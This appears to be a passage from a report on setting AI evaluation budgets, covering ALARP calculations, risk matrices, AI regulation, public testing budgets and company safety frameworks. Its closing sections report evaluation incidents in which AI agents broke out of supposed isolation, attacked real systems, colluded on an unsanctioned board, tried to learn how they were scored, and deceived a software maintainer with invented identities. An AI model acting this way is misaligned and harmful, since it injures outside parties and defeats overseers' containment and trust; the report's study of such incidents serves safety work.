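The fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the other figures are also the same as before.

| Disproportion factor | Testing budget | Chance of finding the fault | Expected harm prevented | Net gain |
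|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain expected harm) | $0.64 million | 72% | $1.30 million | $0.66 million |
| 2 | $0.99 million | 86% | $1.55 million | $0.56 million |
| 3 | $1.19 million | 91% | $1.63 million | $0.44 million |
| 10 | $1.79 million | 97% | $1.75 million | −$0.04 million |

Under ALARP, the operator therefore deliberately spends more than the break-even amount. With a factor of 10, the whole programme costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. The operator acts as if the fault were ten times as likely, since a simple expected-harm calculation would justify the same $1.79 million if the chance were 1 in 100.

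Raising the budget from $0.64 million to $1.79 million costs $1.15 million and prevents only $0.45 million of expected harm, so an economist could object that the money would do more good elsewhere. The best defence of the rule is that a company profits from a risk that other people bear, and so has an incentive to underestimate it. A factor of 2 or 3 is a modest correction for that, and it costs little if the original estimate is right. A factor of 10 is harder to defend unless the estimate of p is very doubtful or the loss estimate leaves out something important.

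The operator should install the $0.5 million interlock, which would remove half the risk, before working out how much to spend on testing for the remaining risk. If it set the testing budget first, a factor of 10 would raise that budget from $0.27 million to $3.7 million for the fault that was three times as hard to find, with a k of $1.5 million. That is far more than the interlock would cost and about twice the harm that even a perfect test could prevent.

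### How risk matrices misrank severe failures

Companies with hundreds of risks rarely calculate each one in this way. They usually plot them on a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one axis and severity on the other. The colour of each square shows how urgent the risk is. At well-run American oil and gas companies, according to MIRI's reliability engineer, a risk in an orange square is tolerable only until somebody can reduce it, and one in a red square may mean shutting down the plant. The highest risk that these companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Some fields accept far more, such as crewed spaceflight, where NASA's limit for a mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew.

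A risk matrix is quick to use and doesn't require precise figures, but it can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company numbers its probability and severity bands from 1 to 4 and multiplies a risk's two band numbers to get its score. Each probability band covers a factor of ten, starting with 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The severity bands start at $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and the last has no upper limit.

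| Failure | Yearly probability | Loss | Score | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged transformers | 1 in 90 | $120 million | 3 × 3 = 9 | $1.3 million |
| Blackout in one city | 1 in 110 | $900 million | 2 × 3 = 6 | $8.2 million |
| Blackout across the country | 1 in 2,000 | $200 billion | 1 × 4 = 4 | $100 million |

The scores rank the three failures in reverse order of importance. The transformers outrank the city blackout because probabilities of 1 in 90 and 1 in 110 fall in different bands, while losses of $120 million and $900 million fall in the same one. The national blackout comes last because the top severity band gives a $200 billion loss the same score as a $1 billion loss. A company that gave most of its testing budget to the highest-scoring failure would spend it on the least important of the three.

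The company can easily fix some of this by adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them, and by extending the severity scale to band 6 for losses above $100 billion. The national blackout then scores 7 and moves to the top. The transformers still score 6 and the city blackout 5, because wide bands always lose some information. MIRI's engineer describes a similar practice in industry. For accidents that could kill tens or thousands of people, assessors extend the matrix and carry out long, detailed studies, in which they call for several layers of protection. The matrix is then a way to decide which risks deserve a proper calculation, and it works reasonably well for that as long as its top band isn't too wide.

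### Rules for AI in infrastructure

The rules for AI in critical infrastructure require or recommend testing, but they leave the company to decide how much is enough.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The developer must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. For infrastructure, the developer assesses its own compliance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

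The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, although the choice can determine almost the entire cost of testing. At 50 cents a test, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 would cost $150, compared with $1.5 million for a rate below 1 in a million.

The Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the code of practice for these models, developers should model severe risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define that term and that experts disagree about which methods qualify.

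American guidance is voluntary. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends staged testing but does not specify a number of tests, a failure rate or a budget. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

Aviation and industrial-control rules give engineers a safety target, such as one failure in a billion hours or Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2, rather than a budget in dollars. The target determines what work is required. A grid operator could adopt a similar target without waiting for AI rules to set one.

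### Have AI developers weakened the methods?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance, which they call "safety revisionism". Their paper focuses on military uses of AI, but they warn that weaker standards there can spread to civilian infrastructure.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In established practice, people first decide how much risk is tolerable, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the limit. If a developer's own argument determines the limit, nothing outside the company prevents it from choosing one that its system already meets.

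They also criticise general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and no test certifies vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can safely control equipment. Red-teamers who don't know where people will use the model can't tell which outputs would be dangerous there.

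Khlaaf and Myers West's broadest objection is that AI companies now decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, often without stating a numerical limit. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis in nuclear power, thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and the public's representatives should judge which are acceptable. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a figure that others could debate.

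Jackson and colleagues conclude that classical risk assessment needs substantial adaptation before it can work for AI. Their reason is that it assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail before they calculate anything. This assumption holds fairly well for a reactor, which has known parts and a defined job. But a general-purpose language model can receive almost any request, and it may give a wrong answer that looks correct.

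Three Mile Island suggests that the difference is one of degree. Before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had called it "conceptually impossible" to draw complete event and fault trees, and the study's team did miss the sequence that melted the core. The study was still useful because it directed attention to the right kind of accident.

The two sides also agree on more than their tone suggests. Khlaaf accepts that many methods for checking software don't work on machine-learning models. But Jackson and colleagues want to develop better risk models for AI, while Khlaaf and Myers West think a system that can't meet established limits shouldn't run critical equipment in the meantime.

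For the grid model, Khlaaf and Myers West have the stronger case. The model has one job, engineers know what an overloaded line does, and an interlock can meet an established standard. Khlaaf also recommends that developers write down the exact conditions a system is designed for, as is done for self-driving cars. The grid operator could define these as ordinary weather, a fixed set of lines and a minimum number of staff on duty, then test the model within those conditions and switch it off outside them.

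Jackson and colleagues' reply is more persuasive for a model that millions of people can use for anything. Nobody can list its operating conditions, and some of the worst dangers come from people who misuse it deliberately. A safety integrity level can't represent the chance that a model will help a criminal attack a power company. General tests of dangerous abilities are a reasonable way to look for that danger, but they can't replace the operator's own assessment, because the developer doesn't know which lines the model will switch or what its interlock can block.

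## How do AI developers and governments set evaluation budgets?

Governments that test AI models usually set a fixed budget, and their testers do what they can with it. Unlike aviation regulators, these governments don't start from a safety target. AI companies publish neither their testing budgets nor a limit on how likely a disaster may be.

### Public budgets

Britain's figures are the clearest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had £66 million for the financial year 2025-26, according to its parent department, DSIT (2025), and was then due to get £60 million a year until 2029-30 "to maintain current operations". A flat budget buys a little less each year as prices rise, and testing is becoming more expensive because the newest models need much longer runs. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets more than five times as much from the same department.

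AISI spends only part of its money on testing, since it also does research and gives grants. It employs more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It also has priority use of public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so it can probably do more than its cash budget alone would allow.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an extra £120 million. That would raise AISI's budget by half, to £90 million a year, if spread over four years, or double it if spread over two.

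The UK government's package came to around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), but only about £415 million is for security. The rest includes a chip design academy, regional projects and investment in British AI companies. Of the £415 million, £165 million goes to biosecurity and £130 million to cyber defence. Spending in these two areas would limit the damage from an attack even if nobody had tested the AI model behind it.

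AISI's £60 million a year is easy to justify by the break-even method. It is a little over $1 per person in Britain, so at $10 million per statistical life, it breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying that year by about 1 in 9 million. That doesn't show that £60 million is the right amount. It is about 0.002% of Britain's GDP, while Charles Jones's uncorrected model justified spending at least 1% of GDP in most simulations on all ways of reducing AI risk.

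The budget of the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is harder to determine. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money itself. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same office under a new name.

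### What companies disclose

No leading AI developer publishes what it spends on safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether a company devotes 1% or 0.01% of its budget to it, or whether the share is rising.

Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to Reuters, about 150 times AISI's £60 million. Total spending is the nearest available comparison, but it overstates the gap between testing and development because it also includes the cost of serving customers and Anthropic's own safety work. Even a narrower measure of development costs would far exceed AISI's funding, which has to cover testing models from several companies.

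### Access, staff and alarm

Outside testers can be limited more by their time with a model than by money. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models. A larger budget would not have prevented two gaps in AISI's access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. Earlier that month, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without sending it to AISI.

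Skilled people are also scarce. AISI pays less than private companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against overstretching its technical staff. AISI therefore has to choose what to test. In its first year, it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available, so its workload depended on how often companies released such models. AISI has since published a tool called optstop, which stops a test once the results are precise enough.

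Governments also change their evaluation budgets in response to alarming events. The Trump administration had scrapped earlier security reviews of AI as too burdensome, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It changed its mind after Anthropic announced its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. CAISI then began voluntary evaluations, and the White House considered making government reviews mandatory. In Britain, the extra £120 million followed a summer in which AI models caused security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes these incidents as "piling pressure on governments".

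Spending more after an incident is reasonable, because the incident is evidence that the danger is real. But a budget that grows only after incidents will be too small for failures that haven't happened yet, and when a failure is rare and severe, its first occurrence may be the disaster that evaluation was meant to prevent.

### What company safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is a company's public policy on how it will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. It is the closest thing most developers have to a published rule on how much evaluation to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published December 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

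| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best promise on every point, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

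The last row shows that a company could triple the median score just by copying promises that its rivals have already made.

A few frameworks say when the company must test. Naver, a South Korean company, promises an evaluation every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Anthropic's framework also set triggers based on time and growth in computing. Such triggers fit Zhang and Esposito's finding that faster change calls for more frequent tests. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for specifying when they will test, mostly because they committed to no regular schedule.

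A trigger determines when a company runs an evaluation. To decide how thorough the evaluation should be, the company also needs a limit on the risk it will accept, but no company states one that combines probability with severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

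No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them. By the rule of three, testers could check that standard by making 300 attempts and confirming that all of them fail. Many frameworks instead use terms like "meaningful uplift" (a significant increase in what a criminal could do) without defining them, so testers can't work out from them how many tests to run.

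Scores for risk modelling ranged from 4% to 41%. Meta came first because it describes scenarios such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. xAI, which came second, lists five steps in using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. But no company gives a probability or a severity for any of its scenarios, so outsiders can't use them to calculate expected harm.

The scores warrant caution because they measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Some of the judgements are subjective, and other assessors have ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta. The scorers also work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of third-placed G42. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February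 2026. The finding about risk limits is more reliable than the scores, because anybody can check whether a framework contains a probability.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The maximum fine is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's yearly expenses. Because the fines are for breaking the company's own promises, a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less.

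### Why a company may spend too little

Even a company that calculated its testing budget carefully could arrive at a figure far below the best one for society. Suppose a developer's new model has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault that would cause $100 billion of damage. Fixing the fault would prevent 90% of the harm, so a perfect test would be worth $900 million. If k, which measures how hard the fault is to find, is $5 million, the best budget for society is $5 million × ln(900/5), or about $26 million.

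Now suppose the company is worth $10 billion. A disaster would bankrupt it, and the victims would never collect the other $90 billion. Its owners therefore stand to lose only a tenth of the total. If s is the share of the harm that falls on the company, its own best budget is

x = k ln(s × prL/k)

which comes to about $14.5 million. If the damage were $1 trillion, society's best budget would rise to about $37.5 million, but the company's would stay at $14.5 million because it has nothing more to lose. A company rich enough to pay may also escape part of the cost, for instance if a court blames the customer who misused the model.

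Delay makes testing even more expensive for the company. If each dollar spent on testing delays the release long enough to lose $4 in sales, that dollar costs the company $5 in total, and the company's best budget falls to about $6.4 million. Society loses much less than the company from the delay, because many of those customers buy from a rival instead.

| What the company takes into account | Testing budget | Chance of finding the fault | Expected harm that better testing could still remove |
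|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm and the price of the tests | $26.0 million | 99.4% | $5 million |
| A tenth of the harm and the price of the tests | $14.5 million | 94% | $50 million |
| A tenth of the harm, the price of the tests and lost sales | $6.4 million | 72% | $250 million |

Between the first row and the last, the company saves about $20 million on tests and leaves $245 million more expected harm in place.

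Rivals also affect what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed the companies to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements. This reasoning is correct for one company, but if every company follows it, standards can fall to those of the least careful.

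Companies also have reasons to spend more. An accident far smaller than a catastrophe may lose them customers and staff, and some AI company leaders worry about catastrophe for reasons other than profit. Without published budgets, outsiders can't check whether these reasons outweigh the reasons to spend less.

### Liability and insurance

Liability raises s by making a company pay for harm to others. California is trying this approach. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over a break-in by AI agents that the company was testing, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

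But a court can't collect more than a company has. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the rest. If the $10 billion company had to carry $40 billion of cover, it and its insurer would together stand to lose half of the $100 billion. If we ignore lost sales, their best joint testing budget would be about $22.5 million.

The insurer would have to inspect the company's testing and charge a lower premium for better testing. If the premium stayed the same whatever the company did, insurance would give the company less reason to test. The insurer would also need a credible estimate of p, and without one it might refuse to cover the worst disasters, which are the ones the company can't pay for.

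### Testers who don't work for the company

Governments can do some of the testing themselves. A public tester doesn't lose sales when a release is delayed, and its findings can protect people who will never buy the product. But it depends on developers' cooperation. AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers, and CAISI's evaluations began as a voluntary arrangement with no clear testing standard.

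Since October 2026, some private testers have worked inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

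These agreements fill a gap, because none of the 12 frameworks included a promise that the company would not interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Embedded assessors can also see what managers do with a bad result, which outsiders normally can't. But they work there with the company's permission, and their presence doesn't change how much the company would lose in a disaster.

According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before they have an agreed standard to audit against.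 An auditor who checks only whether a company keeps its own promises will also have little to check where those promises are vague.

### Delay as a budget

A company can also spend time on safety, which never appears in a testing budget. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision.

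At last year's rate, Anthropic's operating expenses come to about $1.4 billion over six weeks. Most of that spending would still be useful during a six-week delay, because the company would continue to serve customers and do smaller-scale research. If the delay wasted even a tenth of it, the cost would be about $140 million, not counting any sales lost to rivals. That is well above AISI's planned annual budget.

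The benefit is harder to estimate. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic was trying to achieve, which depends on what its staff find and fix in the six weeks. It does show why a company that wants to slow the whole field has little reason to wait alone, since Anthropic gives up six weeks to gain everyone else two or three days.

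The marginal rule applies to time as well as money, so a company should keep waiting as long as the harm prevented by another week outweighs what is lost by waiting. Anthropic has adopted two further delays. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, however small or large an improvement the model is. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The second delay is closer to an aviation target because it ends when the company reaches a standard, though outsiders would need to know what that standard is.

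### When the tests cause the harm

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real systems during several evaluations of their hacking ability. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

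*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

AISI had its own incident, which its *Incident Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail. It happened during an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

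An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When a volunteer maintainer questioned the code, the agent used invented online identities to press for its approval. It also edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

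AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. That is about one run in five, so the behaviour was common under those conditions, but AISI hadn't expected it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. One hint came a week before the alert, when AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

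In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs with correct instructions. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, considered the attempt to deceive real people the most troubling difference from the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

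In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to examine whether a model attacks only because it thinks everything around it is part of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

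AISI found no resulting real-world harm but still calls it "a serious incident" (AISI, 2026). It paused its most dangerous hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work about nine weeks after the alert. By then, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several teams worked on this with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had reported an average of about $10 a run for similar tests. At that rate, the computing for all 122 runs would have cost about $1,200, far less than AISI spent on the clean-up.

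### Adding the danger of testing to the sum

The harm that an evaluation might do belongs in its price. Let c be the price of one test run, a the chance that the run harms somebody outside, and H the average loss when it does. Each dollar of testing then really costs 1 + aH/c dollars, and the best budget is

x = k ln(prL / [k(1 + aH/c)])

If each run costs $10 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100,000 of damage, the expected damage is $100 a run, ten times the price of the computing. For the developer whose best budget for society was $26 million, the best budget then falls to about $14 million. If better containment made such accidents 100 times rarer, the best budget would rise to about $25.5 million. Society would be about $175 million better off, so containment would be worth buying at any price below that.

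The value of a is as hard to estimate as any other small probability. By the rule of three, 122 runs without real-world harm rule out only rates above about 1 in 40. Even that upper bound is too low, because the runs weren't independent. Some of AISI's agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

Containment can also weaken a test. AISI had given its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and an agent without it might look less dangerous than it is. Weakening the test this way lowers the detection probability in the budget formula. As a compromise, AISI controls which parts of the internet an agent can reach and monitors each run so that staff or software can stop it.

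Some questions can be answered without using the real internet. In September 2026, AISI used simulations to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted in July. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had, but it attacked only simulated software projects.
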